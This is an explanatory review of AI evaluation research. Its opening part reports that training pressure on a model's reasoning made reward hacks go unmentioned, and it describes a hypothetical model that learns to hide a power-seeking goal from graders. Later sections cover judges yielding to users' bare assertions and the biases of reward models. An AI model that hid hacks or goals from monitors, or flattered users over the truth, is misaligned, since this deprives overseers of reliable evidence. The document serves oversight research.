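Google had two training runs to compare. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes one in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. That run was small and did not contribute to any production model. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the detailed results, which Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

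During training, features associated with reward hacking became 26% more common in the solutions, while terms related to hacking became 61% less common. The share of hacks that were silent, meaning the model did not mention them in its reasoning, rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% at the end.

To see roughly how these figures fit together, suppose the model produced 1,000 hacks early in training and that this number grew by 26%, the same as the features associated with them.

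| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| All hacks | 1,000 | 1,260 |
| Silent hacks | 112 | 459 |
| Hacks mentioned in the reasoning | 888 | 801 |

Silent hacks would have roughly quadrupled, while mentioned hacks fell by only about 10%. Hacking terms fell much more, by 61%, perhaps because the model still mentioned many of its hacks but wrote less about each one. Someone who counted only those terms would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. A monitor that relied on the model mentioning its hacks could have caught at most 88.8% of them at the start and 63.6% at the end.

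Google compared this with a similar run in which the grader could no longer see the reasoning, and where mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. Reasoning can change during training for many reasons. For example, a model may learn to write more briefly and so mention everything less often. If that explained the fall, it should have appeared in both runs, so the comparison is fairly good evidence that the penalty on the reasoning reduced the mentions.

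The comparison is weaker evidence about hacking itself. Mentions of hacking stayed level in the second run, but the share of hacks that went unmentioned could still have grown if hacking increased. The level mentions also don't show whether the penalty caused the 26% rise. One pair of runs gives little idea of how much the result would vary by chance, and "comparable" runs may differ in ways that matter.

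The result can't be applied directly to Google's released models either, because a small run may put much more or much less pressure on the reasoning than an exposure that affects a few environments in a large run. But it shows that an accident in a developer's own training software can also cause the effect OpenAI produced deliberately.

### What a null result can miss

OpenAI found no comparable damage in its own models. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* assesses the company's investigation, which Redwood's staff read in draft. According to Redwood, graders could see the reasoning during some of the reinforcement learning for recent OpenAI models. OpenAI discovered this when it built a system to detect such access automatically and ran it on past training. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories.

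Redwood reports that OpenAI judged substantial effects unlikely, and mostly agrees. Redwood estimates that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern it would otherwise have had about deploying these models. Its remaining doubts come from the limits of two tests.

OpenAI compared the scores of graders that could read the reasoning with those of graders that could not. They agreed about as often as a pair of graders that both lacked access but had slightly different prompts. Redwood points out that if a slight change of prompt alters 3% of verdicts, this comparison could not rule out that seeing the reasoning alters 1%.

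The other test used Guan and colleagues' monitorability score, which stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. Redwood adds that OpenAI reran training for another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but did not rerun training for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

Redwood then describes a hypothetical case that would pass both tests. In 0.1% of the affected trajectories, the model mentions in its reasoning that it wants to gain power for itself. The grader lowers the reward in those trajectories and ignores the reasoning in all others. Over time, the model stops mentioning this goal but otherwise reasons as before.

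The share of all trajectories in which the grader reacts is

1.5% × 0.1% = 0.015 × 0.001 = 0.000015

or 15 in a million. Redwood's review prints 0.00015, which is ten times too high. That would be the right product for another of its examples, in which the reasoning changes 1% of the grader's scores.

Comparing graders would be unlikely to reveal such a rare reaction. In a sample of 10,000 affected trajectories, about ten would contain the admission. If the graders already disagreed on 3% of cases, the sample would have about 300 ordinary disagreements, and that number would typically vary by 17 through chance alone, so ten more would not stand out. The monitorability score would not reveal the change either, because in this example the model's reasoning still shows the behaviours that the score covers.

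Such a small share could still matter because frontier training runs are so large. Redwood supposes that the run might have involved ten trillion tokens, so a share of 0.00015 would put 1.5 billion tokens under pressure. Redwood thinks this is plausibly more reinforcement learning than in almost any published research on how quickly monitorability deteriorates. The corrected share for the hypothetical case gives only 150 million tokens, which weakens the argument for that case. But the comparison is very uncertain anyway, because OpenAI does not disclose how much reinforcement learning it does.

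OpenAI also ran experiments to measure how much training it takes to change the reasoning. Redwood reports that all but one of these experiments put pressure on the reasoning in more samples than the training of any released model did. Redwood finds this evidence compelling for the properties OpenAI tested, such as how confident the reasoning sounds. But different properties may change at different speeds, and Redwood would like to see similar experiments on rare admissions of misaligned goals.

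Even in the hypothetical case, Redwood expects that the model's reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was planning it, so a monitor could still catch the action. But developers would lose an early warning that the model had harmful goals. Redwood tentatively estimates a 3% chance that the accidental training suppressed this kind of evidence, and adds that, if it did, the underlying tendency could spread to later models trained on this one's outputs.

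A reader's estimate of the remaining risk depends partly on how much they trust OpenAI. OpenAI staff told Redwood that they thought the hypothetical case unlikely but could not share their reasons. Redwood considers the investigation very reasonable if one assumes that the undisclosed facts favour OpenAI, but not at all convincing if one assumes that the company chose its evidence to reassure people. OpenAI did add answers to Redwood's most important questions before publication.

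### Finding a leak

The simplest way to find this kind of leak is to read exactly what the evaluator receives. Reading the environment's description or the grader's instructions is not enough, because the error may be in the code that assembles the input. Redwood suggests checking 100 random samples of the exact input to the reward function or reward model.

If a fraction p of the samples contain the reasoning, the probability that n random samples include at least one of them is

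1 − (1 − p)^n

For p = 0.08 and n = 100, this is 1 − 0.92^100, or 99.98%. The same check would almost certainly miss the earlier fault in Opus 4.6.

| Share of samples exposed | Chance of finding one in 100 | Samples needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 8% (Mythos Preview) | 99.98% | 36 |
| 1.5% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 78% | 199 |
| 0.01% (upper limit for the earlier Opus 4.6 error) | 1% | About 30,000 |

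These figures are valid only if the reader recognises the reasoning and knows that it should not be there. Redwood itself notes that some people at Anthropic may not have known that the company wanted to keep reasoning out of the reward.

Sampling at random is also inefficient when only some environments have the fault. An error in one environment's code may expose the reasoning in every episode there, so reading a few inputs from each environment would find the error even in environments that training rarely uses. Redwood also recommends concentrating some checks on especially influential parts of training, such as the end. Checking a finished run is too late to protect that model, but it can keep the same error out of the next model's training. If Anthropic had found the error while training Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6, it could have corrected it before training Mythos Preview.

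Another method tests whether the reasoning affects the score. The developer takes a trajectory, changes only the reasoning and scores it again. If the grader is a deterministic program, any change in the score proves that the reasoning reached the grader. An AI grader may give different scores to identical inputs, so the developer has to score each version several times and compare the averages.

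This works well for large effects and poorly for small ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting an average shift of d points at the usual 5% significance level, the developer needs roughly

16 × (s / d)² scores for each version

where s is the standard deviation of the grader's scores for identical inputs. If s is one point on a ten-point scale, detecting a half-point shift takes about 64 scores per version. In one of Redwood's examples, access to the reasoning moves the score by one point only 1% of the time. If the shift is always in the same direction, the average is 0.01 points, and detecting it takes about 160,000 scores per version.

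Replacing one harmless chain of reasoning with another may leave the score unchanged even if the grader reads every word, so inserting or removing an explicit plan to cheat is a better test of whether grading would teach a model to conceal its reasoning. A developer worried about rare admissions would have to insert those as well.

Redwood also proposes measuring the size of the effect as the average difference between the rewards from graders with and without access to the reasoning, divided by the standard deviation of the reward during training. If this ratio were 0.0001, Redwood estimates that training on N trajectories would change the reasoning about as much as training on 0.0001 × N trajectories in which the reasoning alone determined the reward. This approximation should hold best for simple training methods with small learning rates, and Redwood knows of no strong evidence against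 it.

Preventing access is easier than measuring a weak influence. One forum reader pointed out that software teams routinely run automated tests before deploying a change, and that such a test could check for this error. It could, for example, put a unique string into the reasoning of a dummy episode, run the environment's real reward code, and fail if the string appears anywhere in a grader's input. Nobody would have to judge whether the grader would have reacted to the reasoning. However, the test would have to cover every environment and run again whenever someone changed the code.

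### Processes and other causes

Redwood thinks Anthropic should have caught the error much sooner. It estimates that noticing the problem in Opus 4.6 or Sonnet 4.6 should have taken a few person-hours, and that setting up a fairly reliable process for catching faulty environments before training would have taken about two person-weeks. Such estimates are easier to make once the fault is known, but Anthropic had already disclosed one exposure in Opus 4.6, which was a good reason to check the rest of its environments. Redwood guesses that many groups were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for checking all of them, though it calls this wild speculation.

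Redwood is more worried about what similar mistakes could do in future. A developer that relies on a test to decide whether a model is safe needs to know that training has not, even accidentally, optimised the model to pass it. Redwood expects such errors to become more likely as AI systems take over more of the development work and people have less time to check each part. Anthropic does not believe that the mistakes it found while developing Mythos Preview pose significant safety risks at that model's level of capability, but says that the same standard of rigour would be insufficient for more capable models.

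In its critique of Anthropic, Redwood praises the company for disclosing the errors and does not consider the lapse typical of its safety work. Redwood notes that the safety case for Mythos Preview does not depend much on readable reasoning, so keeping graders from seeing the reasoning was not a top priority. It also congratulated OpenAI on apparently having avoided the problem, partly because OpenAI's models seemed so willing to describe their misbehaviour. OpenAI later found that its own graders had seen reasoning too, so candid reasoning is evidently not a reliable sign to outsiders that a laboratory's graders cannot read it.

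Both of Redwood's reviews caution that accidental exposure may not be the main reason reasoning becomes less informative. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the critique, guesses that Anthropic's models write down significantly less of their reasoning than OpenAI's, largely because of training pressure, but that the accidental exposures are not the main source of that pressure. He suspects that the models don't distinguish sharply between their reasoning and their output, so that training on one affects the other. *[Research Note] Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT* reports this kind of spillover in small models.

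Training data is another possible cause. Laboratories often train a new model on text from earlier ones, so it can pick up their habits even if its own graders never see any reasoning. Anthropic says that Mythos Preview learned early in its training from transcripts of earlier Claude models, which had learned from still earlier ones, going back to models that had some incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning. Some of the data also passed through filters that could read the reasoning. Removing a leak from the current reward code would not undo the effects of this data.

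*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, a November 2026 study by Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI, examined such causes by measuring how well a model can solve problems without writing any reasoning and how well it can control what its reasoning contains. Models whose initial training made them better at predicting text, and models with certain changes to their architecture, could do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data could increase a model's control over its reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues consider both of these indirect measures imperfect, but expect models to become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

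Developers may also miss such changes because they have no test for them. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro has more control over its reasoning than any other current model, and that nobody knew this when Google released it because the benchmark that measures this ability did not yet exist.

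## Judging an answer with and without the conversation before it

Many questions to chatbots leave out important details. "Is coffee good for you?" has one good answer for a healthy adult and another for someone with high blood pressure, and an earlier message may have shown which one applies. An evaluator that doesn't see the earlier messages has to guess what the user needed. But those messages can also sway an evaluator towards the wrong answer, and some evaluators barely use the context they have.

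### Supplying what the asker left out

In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of giving evaluators more information about the asker. They started with 3,580 queries from five datasets used for testing language models. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all classified 1,881 of these as needing more context. In practice, that context could come from earlier turns or from stored memory of the user. The researchers did not know the real askers' circumstances, so they used the models to invent them.

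The invented context consisted of follow-up questions and answers. For the coffee query, one question was "Do you have hypertension?", with the answer "Yes". For a query about a five-day trip to Switzerland, the possible answers to a question about budget were economy, mid-range and luxury. The researchers kept the questions that all three models rated as important, about nine per query, and GPT-4o chose a consistent set of answers. People who checked a sample of 154 queries considered about 76% of the questions important and 90% of the answer sets realistic.

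Evaluators then compared pairs of responses from different models. In the first arrangement, neither the models nor the evaluators had the context. In the second, only the evaluators had it, and in the third, both did. Three people compared the responses to each of 100 queries per pair of models, and five AI judges did so for the full set.

The researchers measured agreement as the share of evaluators who sided with the majority. When only the evaluators had the context, average agreement over the three pairs of models rose from 69% to 73% among people and from 68% to 78% among AI judges. But three evaluators choosing between two responses by coin toss would average 75% agreement, and five would average 69%. The option of declaring a tie lowers both baselines somewhat, but people's agreement was still not far above chance.

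Context also changed which model won. The table shows the first model's lead in percentage points, with a minus sign where the second model won more often.

| Pair and evaluator | No context | Evaluator only | Evaluator and models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash, AI judges | −14 | +8 | +36 |
| GPT-4o v Gemini 1.5 Flash, people | −9 | −10 | +20 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B, AI judges | 0 | −10 | +51 |
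| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v Llama 3.1 405B, people | +21 | +9 | +31 |
| Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large, AI judges | +16 | −6 | +28 |
| Gemma 2 27B v Jamba 1.5 Large, people | −15 | −13 | +15 |

The middle column best isolates the effect of showing context to the evaluator, because the responses were the same as in the first column. With context, the AI judges reversed two results and broke a near tie, but people picked the same overall winner in every pair. The larger changes in the last column came partly from the models writing different responses. The human results are also imprecise because each comparison used at most 100 queries, so a lead of less than about 20 points could be chance.

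Malaviya and colleagues also asked evaluators to explain their choices, and used GPT-4o to sort the explanations. When evaluators had context, the share of explanations that cited surface features such as style, tone, clarity and length fell by 5 to 7 percentage points, and evaluators wrote more about relevance, correctness and completeness. Part of this shift comes from the method, because the researchers counted adherence to the context as a reason about content, which only evaluators with the context could cite. Those evaluators also had to check each response against every follow-up answer before choosing, so the procedure changed along with the information.

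Giving context only to the evaluator helps show which users a model's default answers suit. Used as a training signal, it would penalise a policy for failing to meet needs it could not have known about. The policy might learn to ask about them, but it might instead learn to assume the circumstances most common in the training data.

### When the history misleads

A conversation contains people's opinions as well as their needs. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, tested whether a model treats an opposing answer differently when it comes from a user. They gave eight models multiple-choice questions from five datasets and collected cases where another model answered differently. The first model was right in about half of these cases, and the other model was right in the rest.

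Each model then saw the opposing answer in two formats. In the conversation format, a user's follow-up message presented that answer with its full reasoning and asked the model to reconsider. In the side-by-side format, a single prompt presented both answers and asked the model to choose the more accurate one. Seven of the eight models adopted the opposing answer more often in conversation, and the difference was statistically significant for five of them. Llama 4 Maverick adopted it 65.1% of the time in conversation and 40.6% side by side. GPT-4o mini was the exception, at 37.6% in conversation and 46.1% side by side.

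Kim and Khashabi also tried shorter objections. The table gives averages over the eight models. Its last column shows the final accuracy if half of the original answers were right, which is 50% plus half the difference between the other two columns.

| How the model met the other answer | Gave up a right answer | Corrected a wrong answer | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side by side | 31% | 56% | 62% |
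| User's message with full reasoning | 45% | 66% | 61% |
| "Are you sure? I think the answer is C." | 43% | 65% | 61% |
| "The answer should be C." | 76% | 93% | 59% |
| Impersonal message with the answer only | 16% | 32% | 58% |

An assertion with no argument was the most persuasive. The side-by-side format improved accuracy only slightly, because models that resisted more of the wrong objections also resisted more of the right ones. The format matters more if giving up a right answer is worse than keeping a wrong one. Kim and Khashabi suggest that users who want to correct a model should open a new session and present the disagreement as something to evaluate. The same layout would suit a judge, but the experiment did not test judges that read a transcript of someone else's argument, and it used only multiple-choice questions and scripted objections.

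A judge's earlier verdicts can also affect its later ones. In *AMEL*, Temkit (2026) asked 12 models for yes-or-no verdicts on code, forum comments and meals. The models gave some verdicts in a fresh conversation and others after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts, 90% of which were the same. The history shifted the chance of a given verdict by about five percentage points on average. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as 50, and the shift was about twice as large for items on which the model was already uncertain. According to the paper, verdicts moved towards the earlier ones, but the average shift it reports is negative, which under its printed formula would mean that they moved away. Temkit's advice to judge each item in a fresh context works in either case.

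Developers can also accidentally leave a judge's past scores in its input. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) examines revised drafts that still carry the previous version's score as a tag. For GPT-4.1, the presence of an earlier score seemed to matter more than its size. A judge of the new draft may need the user's original request and the feedback, but it doesn't need the old score.

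### Judging against supplied documents

Context can include documents, for example when an assistant answers from search results or summarises a report. The judge then has to read the source as well as the answers. Xu, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *Does Context Matter?*, built a test of this skill called ContextualJudgeBench. It has 2,000 pairs of responses, and the judge has to apply four criteria in order:

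1. If one response declines to answer, decide whether the documents contain an answer.
2. If both responses answer, prefer the one that the documents support better.
3. If both are equally well supported, prefer the more complete one.
4. If both are equally complete, prefer the more concise one.

Some of the pairs came from existing human ratings. For others, a language model wrote or altered a response to introduce a particular fault, such as an invented fact or a missing point. Every judge saw each pair twice, with the order of the responses reversed the second time. It got credit only if it was right both times, so guessing would score 25%.

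The best of the 20 models tested, OpenAI's o1, scored 55.3%. The best model trained specifically for judging scored 51.4%.

| What o1 had to recognise | Questions | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| An answer is better than a refusal, because the documents contain one | 96.0% | – |
| A refusal is better, because they do not | 48.4% | – |
| The better-supported response | 84.4% | 59.2% |
| The more complete response | 48.4% | 63.7% |
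| The more concise response | 15.3% | 27.0% |

When one response was a refusal, o1 strongly favored the response that gave an answer, even if the documents didn't support it. A policy trained against such a judge could learn to invent answers when a search returns nothing useful. On the question-answering pairs that tested conciseness, o1 did worse than chance. The padded responses averaged 281 tokens and the concise ones 116, so o1 probably favored longer responses despite its instructions.

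Some correct verdicts also rested on the wrong criterion. Xu and colleagues used GPT-4o to check the explanations of six judges, and accuracy fell by about 20 points when they counted only verdicts reached for the right reason. Telling judges which criterion to apply helped only a little. A majority vote of several judges rarely beat the best judge in the group.

MiniCheck, a narrower seven-billion-parameter evaluator that detects unsupported claims, did better on one part of the task, choosing the better-supported summary 70.4% of the time. But it judged only 20.4% of the justified refusals correctly, so it could not replace a general judge. These models date from early 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably score higher.

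### A reward model that ignores the prompt

Reward models can also make the more basic mistake of scoring a response with almost no regard for the question. *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* (Mao, Xu et al., 2025) shows how ordinary training allows this. The Bradley–Terry loss depends only on the gap between two responses' scores, and each pair usually appears in the training data with only one prompt, so the model never has to learn that a different prompt could reverse the preference. If the chosen responses tend to be longer or more polished, the model can reduce the loss by rewarding those features alone.

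To test for this, Mao and colleagues took an existing reward model, QRM-Llama3-8B, and a set of training pairs. They kept both responses in each pair but replaced the prompt with others drawn at random from the dataset, so two pumpkin pie recipes might appear under a question about tax. The differences between the paired responses' scores stayed centred on their original values, although one would expect them to shrink when neither response is much use for the new prompt.

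*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (2025) found that scores changed relatively little when the question was deleted from the input, leaving only the worked solution. Without the question, a reward model can often assess whether a solution is coherent and complete, but it cannot determine whether the solution answers what the user asked.

Mao and colleagues split the difference between two responses' scores into a part that depends on the prompt and a part that doesn't:

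Δr(prompt) = Δr_related(prompt) + Δr_free

They choose Δr_free so that, once it is removed, the reward model has no overall preference between the two responses across prompts:

average over prompts of σ(Δr(prompt) − Δr_free) = ½

The average gives more weight to prompts that were more likely to produce those two responses. Suppose the first response leads by 3 points under its own prompt, and by 2 and 1 under two other prompts, all with equal weight. Subtracting 2 from each lead leaves 1, 0 and −1, whose sigmoids average exactly ½. So Δr_free is 2, and only one point of the three-point lead depends on the prompt.

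During training, the method updates the reward model mainly on pairs with a small or negative prompt-free difference. It sets the others aside and may return to them later. If the model already scores the winning response higher regardless of the question, more training on that pair would mostly strengthen this bias.

The researchers tested this on data in which 80% of the chosen responses were the longer ones. A small reward model trained in the ordinary way quickly learned to favour length, and averaged 50.6% accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. With their method, it averaged 55.8%. On ordinary preference data, the method raised an eight-billion-parameter reward model from 72% to 82%, while RRM, a rival method that adds constructed pairs to the data, reached 77%.

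They also used the reward models to choose training data for a chat model, which they tested on MT-Bench, where each question has a follow-up. The chat model scored 8.44 on the first turn and 8.03 on the second, compared with 7.83 and 6.51 under ordinary reward training. A reward model whose scores depend more on the prompt might well help most when the prompt includes an earlier exchange, but the experiment doesn't establish that this explains the larger gain on the second turn.

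The split assumes that the score is the sum of the two parts, which may not be true of every reward model. For this reason, Mao and colleagues use it to select training pairs and do not use the prompt-related part as a score. *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) pursues the same aim by training the reward model to favour responses that match the intention behind the prompt. A developer with a finished reward model can swap the prompts as a simple check that needs no new labels. In a long conversation, the developer could replace only the earlier turns to see whether the score depends on them.

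### Scoring one reply or the whole conversation

An evaluator that uses the history properly may still favour the wrong reply if it cannot see what comes next. Standard training usually scores only the latest reply, so a clarifying question looks worse than a full answer because it hasn't yet solved anything.

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *CollabLLM*, score a reply by what it leads to. After the policy writes a reply, a second language model plays the user and continues the conversation for a few turns. The simulated user has a goal that the policy cannot see. The reply's score is

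average over simulated continuations of R(conversation so far + reply + continuation)

where

R = task success − min(λ × tokens, 1) + interactivity

Task success depends on the final product, for example whether the code passes its tests. The second term penalises conversations that make the user read and write a lot, and λ sets how severe the penalty is. An AI judge rates interactivity from 0 to 1.

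In one example, a user asks for a function that splits a text file into words. One reply supplies code that also, unasked, converts the text to lower case and removes common words. The other reply first asks the user about such choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness rates the code higher. Both replies score zero on a test of the immediate result, because the code is wrong and the clarifying question contains no code. When the scoring includes two simulated turns, the clarifying question scores much higher because it leads to a correct function.

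Wu and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model this way. On mathematics problems, it was right 16.5% of the time by the end of the conversation, compared with 11.0% before training and 12.5% when the original model was prompted to ask questions. On coding problems, the figures were 13.0%, 9.3% and 11.0%. In a separate comparison on document writing, rewards based on the immediate reply did worse than rewards with simulated turns, even when both used the same measures of success, length and interactivity.

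The researchers also had 201 people write documents with one of the assistants. With the trained model, user satisfaction was 17.6% higher and people spent 10.4% less time than with the original. On a separate set of questions, the trained model asked for clarification on 52.8% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16.3%. But it also learned to ask when it didn't need to, and the share of clear questions it answered directly fell from 90.4% to 72.3%. One participant complained of having to repeat information.

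| What the evaluator scores | What it tends to reward | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| The last message and the reply | An answer that looks complete | Broken earlier instructions, contradictions |
| The reply with the earlier turns | Consistency with what the user has said | Whether a question or a guess pays off |
| The reply with simulated later turns | Replies that help the user reach the goal | Ways in which real users differ from the simulation |
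| The whole conversation, with one score | Reaching the goal by the end | Which reply helped and which did harm |

Whether the training works can depend on how realistic the simulated user is. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, trained assistants on whole conversations of up to five exchanges. Two AI judges scored each conversation using a summary of what the user wanted, which was hidden from the assistant. The researchers changed only the simulated user and kept the judges and their rubric the same.

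When the assistant was trained with a language model playing the user, it earned higher rewards during training but won only 51% of comparisons with the untrained version in a study with 283 people. When it was trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages, it won 58%. Role-playing models tend to be cooperative and predictable, while real people rephrase things confusingly and skip steps. On a benchmark of real tasks, the choice of simulator mattered most for creative writing and made no significant difference for mathematics or coding. CollabLLM also used a role-playing model and still improved people's experience, so such simulators can be useful, but gains measured against them need to be checked with people.

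Scoring a whole conversation also requires a judge that can find a fault anywhere in it. *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of conversations about the same documents, with a single flaw in one turn of one conversation. Some flaws were visible only across turns, such as an assistant contradicting its earlier claim or forgetting an instruction from the start. To get credit, a judge had to identify the better conversation, the faulty turn and the type of fault. Weaker judges tended to report the same type of fault regardless of what had gone wrong, and rewriting the prompt for a middling judge did not make it as good as the best. A judge like that might still be adequate for ranking two assistants, but its feedback on individual turns would mislead training.

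Judges often agree about long conversations. In *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a benchmark of long dialogues, three judges made 77,481 decisions about individual items, and pairs of judges agreed 94.1% of the time on average. One judge was three to four points more lenient, but all three ranked the tested models in nearly the same order. Judges that agree may still share a bias. *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) compares judges' scores with a more independent standard, participants' own reports of whether their conversation had succeeded.

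## Whether the evaluator should know who the user is

Earlier turns of a conversation can reveal what a user needs, and often something about who the user is. A stored profile may add an age, a home country or a history of ratings. Two people who ask the same question may want different answers, and an evaluator without information about them can only score for some kind of average user. But giving the evaluator this information may lead it to score the same answer higher or lower because of who asked, and a policy that has the information can learn which users are easy to please.

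### How a reward model averages people

Developers usually pool comparisons from many people, and the reward model does not see who made each choice. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term hidden context for any fact that influences a choice but is missing from the reward model's input. They prove that a reward model fitted with the Bradley–Terry loss then ranks answers by their Borda count, which is also a well-known voting rule. An answer's Borda count is the average rate at which it beats the alternatives:

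Borda(a) = average over the other answers b of P(a preferred to b)

The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs of answers. Suppose a question has three possible answers, and 40% of users rank A first, C second and B last, while the other 60% rank B first, A second and C last.

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 40% | 100% | 70% |
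| B | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
| C | 0% | 40% | – | 20% |

The reward model scores A highest, so the policy learns to give everyone A, although most users prefer B to A. Fitting the Bradley–Terry formula to these figures gives scores of about 1.5 for A, 1.2 for B and 0 for C. The model therefore predicts that 58% of users prefer A to B, but only 40% do. A scores higher than B because the comparisons include C, which everyone ranks below A. If the developer had collected comparisons between A and B alone, B would have scored higher.

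A is a decent compromise because nobody gets their last choice, whereas 40% of users would if everyone got B. But an evaluator given each user's group could score A highest for the 40% and B highest for the 60%, so everyone would get their first choice.

Averaging can harm a minority much more. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most of the customers are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose, for illustration, that the information is worth 10 points to the 20% of students who need it and −1 point to the rest, who find it annoying. Its average value is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, so the chatbot should include it, but an answer that mentions the grant wins only 20% of comparisons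 with one that leaves it out. Comparisons record which answer people preferred but not how strongly they preferred it. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from anonymous comparisons, no matter how many it has.

Borda count also gives raters a reason to lie. In the three-answer example, the 60% could falsely rank A last. A would then win 40% of its comparisons on average, B 60% and C 50%, and the policy would learn to answer with B.

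One remedy that needs no information about identity is to train a reward model to output a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number, so that a wide range signals hidden disagreement. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful response and others the less harmful one, with no labels to show which was which. The visible text explained 53% of the variation in scores, compared with 89% and 77% when they trained on each kind of data separately. When they judged responses by the low end of the range, one version of the model scored the harmful response higher 13.4% of the time instead of 32.1% on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into breaking its rules, and was no less accurate about helpfulness. The hidden fact in this experiment was the raters' instructions, but the same method could flag answers on which different groups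 of users disagree.

### Reward models that know the rater

A personalised reward model predicts what a particular person would choose, usually based on a few of their earlier choices. According to *PerSPL* (2026), the main difficulty is that the model has to learn each user's tastes from that user's limited feedback, whereas a model of the whole population can learn from everyone's ratings.

Some of the reported gains are large. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a personalised reward model on data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots' answers. The model was right 59.8% of the time with one earlier comparison per user and 72.7% with three. A fourth made no difference. *PersRM-R1* (2025) reports 93.8% and 94.6% on two tests of personal preference, where a standard reward model scored 67.8% and 69.2%. Those two models were also trained differently, so the gap overstates the benefit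 of information about the user alone.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, isolated that information. In their model, the score that user u would give a response is

score = e · V(w̄ + δ_u)

Here, e is the list of numbers an existing reward model uses to represent the prompt and the response. V contains a small set of possible tastes, w̄ is how much the population as a whole cares about each one, and δ_u is how user u differs from the population. Setting every δ_u to zero makes the model treat all users the same, and the change in accuracy shows how much it gained from knowing the user.

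For artificial users with strongly opposed tastes, modeling each user's tastes separately raised the share of choices predicted correctly from 52% to 91%. There was no measurable gain on real people's choices in two datasets, PRISM, with raters from 75 countries, and Community Alignment, with raters from five. In a sample of 200 Community Alignment users, who had a median of 225 comparisons each, the personal terms changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point. They did not help even for users with at least 250 comparisons, and they lowered accuracy by 1.2 points for new users with only five. The shared part of the model improved on the original reward model by three points.

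Eldagla and colleagues also reran LoRe, an earlier personalised method, and found it less accurate than the reward model it was supposed to improve. LoRe's developers had published higher figures, but correspondence with them indicated that a bug in their data preparation had affected the results.

These results don't show that people want the same things. When the researchers planted an artificial taste in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83%, so the method can find a strong, consistent taste with that amount of data. It could still miss weaker tastes, or ones that the underlying reward model doesn't represent in this form. Raters may also disagree mostly for reasons specific to each question, in which case their past choices would predict little. Even then, a fact the user states, such as a nut allergy, can matter a great deal, and their earlier ratings of poems wouldn't reveal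 it.

### Changing only the identity

A swap test checks whether an evaluator misuses what it knows about people. The researcher keeps the answer fixed and changes the stated identity of whoever requested or wrote it, so a change in the score cannot reflect the answer's quality.

Kumar, He and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models*, gave reward models a question and two copies of the same answer that differed only in a prefix, such as "I am a woman." An unbiased model would choose each copy half the time. A model trained on legal advice from Reddit chose the "woman" copy over the "man" copy 90.5% of the time, and over a copy with no prefix 98.8% of the time. It chose "I am black." over "I am white." 79.4% of the time.

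These figures measure how consistent the preference was, not how strong, because even a tiny preference can decide between identical answers. Kumar and colleagues therefore also added prefixes to pairs in which one answer was better. The legal-advice model was normally right 79% of the time, but its accuracy fell by 18 points when only the worse answer had the prefix "I am a woman." On questions about human resources, accuracy fell to 47%, below chance, when the better answer had the "man" prefix and the worse one had the "woman" prefix.

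The direction of the bias depended on the training data. Models trained on Reddit answers favoured "woman" and, less consistently, "black". Those trained on Anthropic's data, in which machines wrote the responses, preferred answers with no prefix and tended to favour "white" over "black". The underlying language models' preferences became more alike after this training, which also suggests that the preference data was the main source of the bias. To reduce it, the researchers trained on three copies of each example with randomly chosen prefixes. This greatly reduced the prefixes' effect on accuracy and did little harm to performance on ordinary examples. Training with racial prefixes also reduced the effect of gender prefixes, though by less than training with gender prefixes did.

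The prefixes in this study describe the writer of the answer, but chatbots rarely describe themselves as women. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) instead changed the identity of the person in the request, and they used a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2. They chose requests for which race or gender should make no difference, such as cooking instructions, and scored the same response under both versions of the request.

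| | White v black | Male v female |
|---|---|---|
| Average difference in score | +0.24 | +0.24 |
| Comparisons in which the white or male version scored higher | 69.0% | 73.8% |
| Difference for responses written for the white or male version | +0.33 | +0.38 |
| Difference for responses written for the black or female version | +0.15 | +0.09 |

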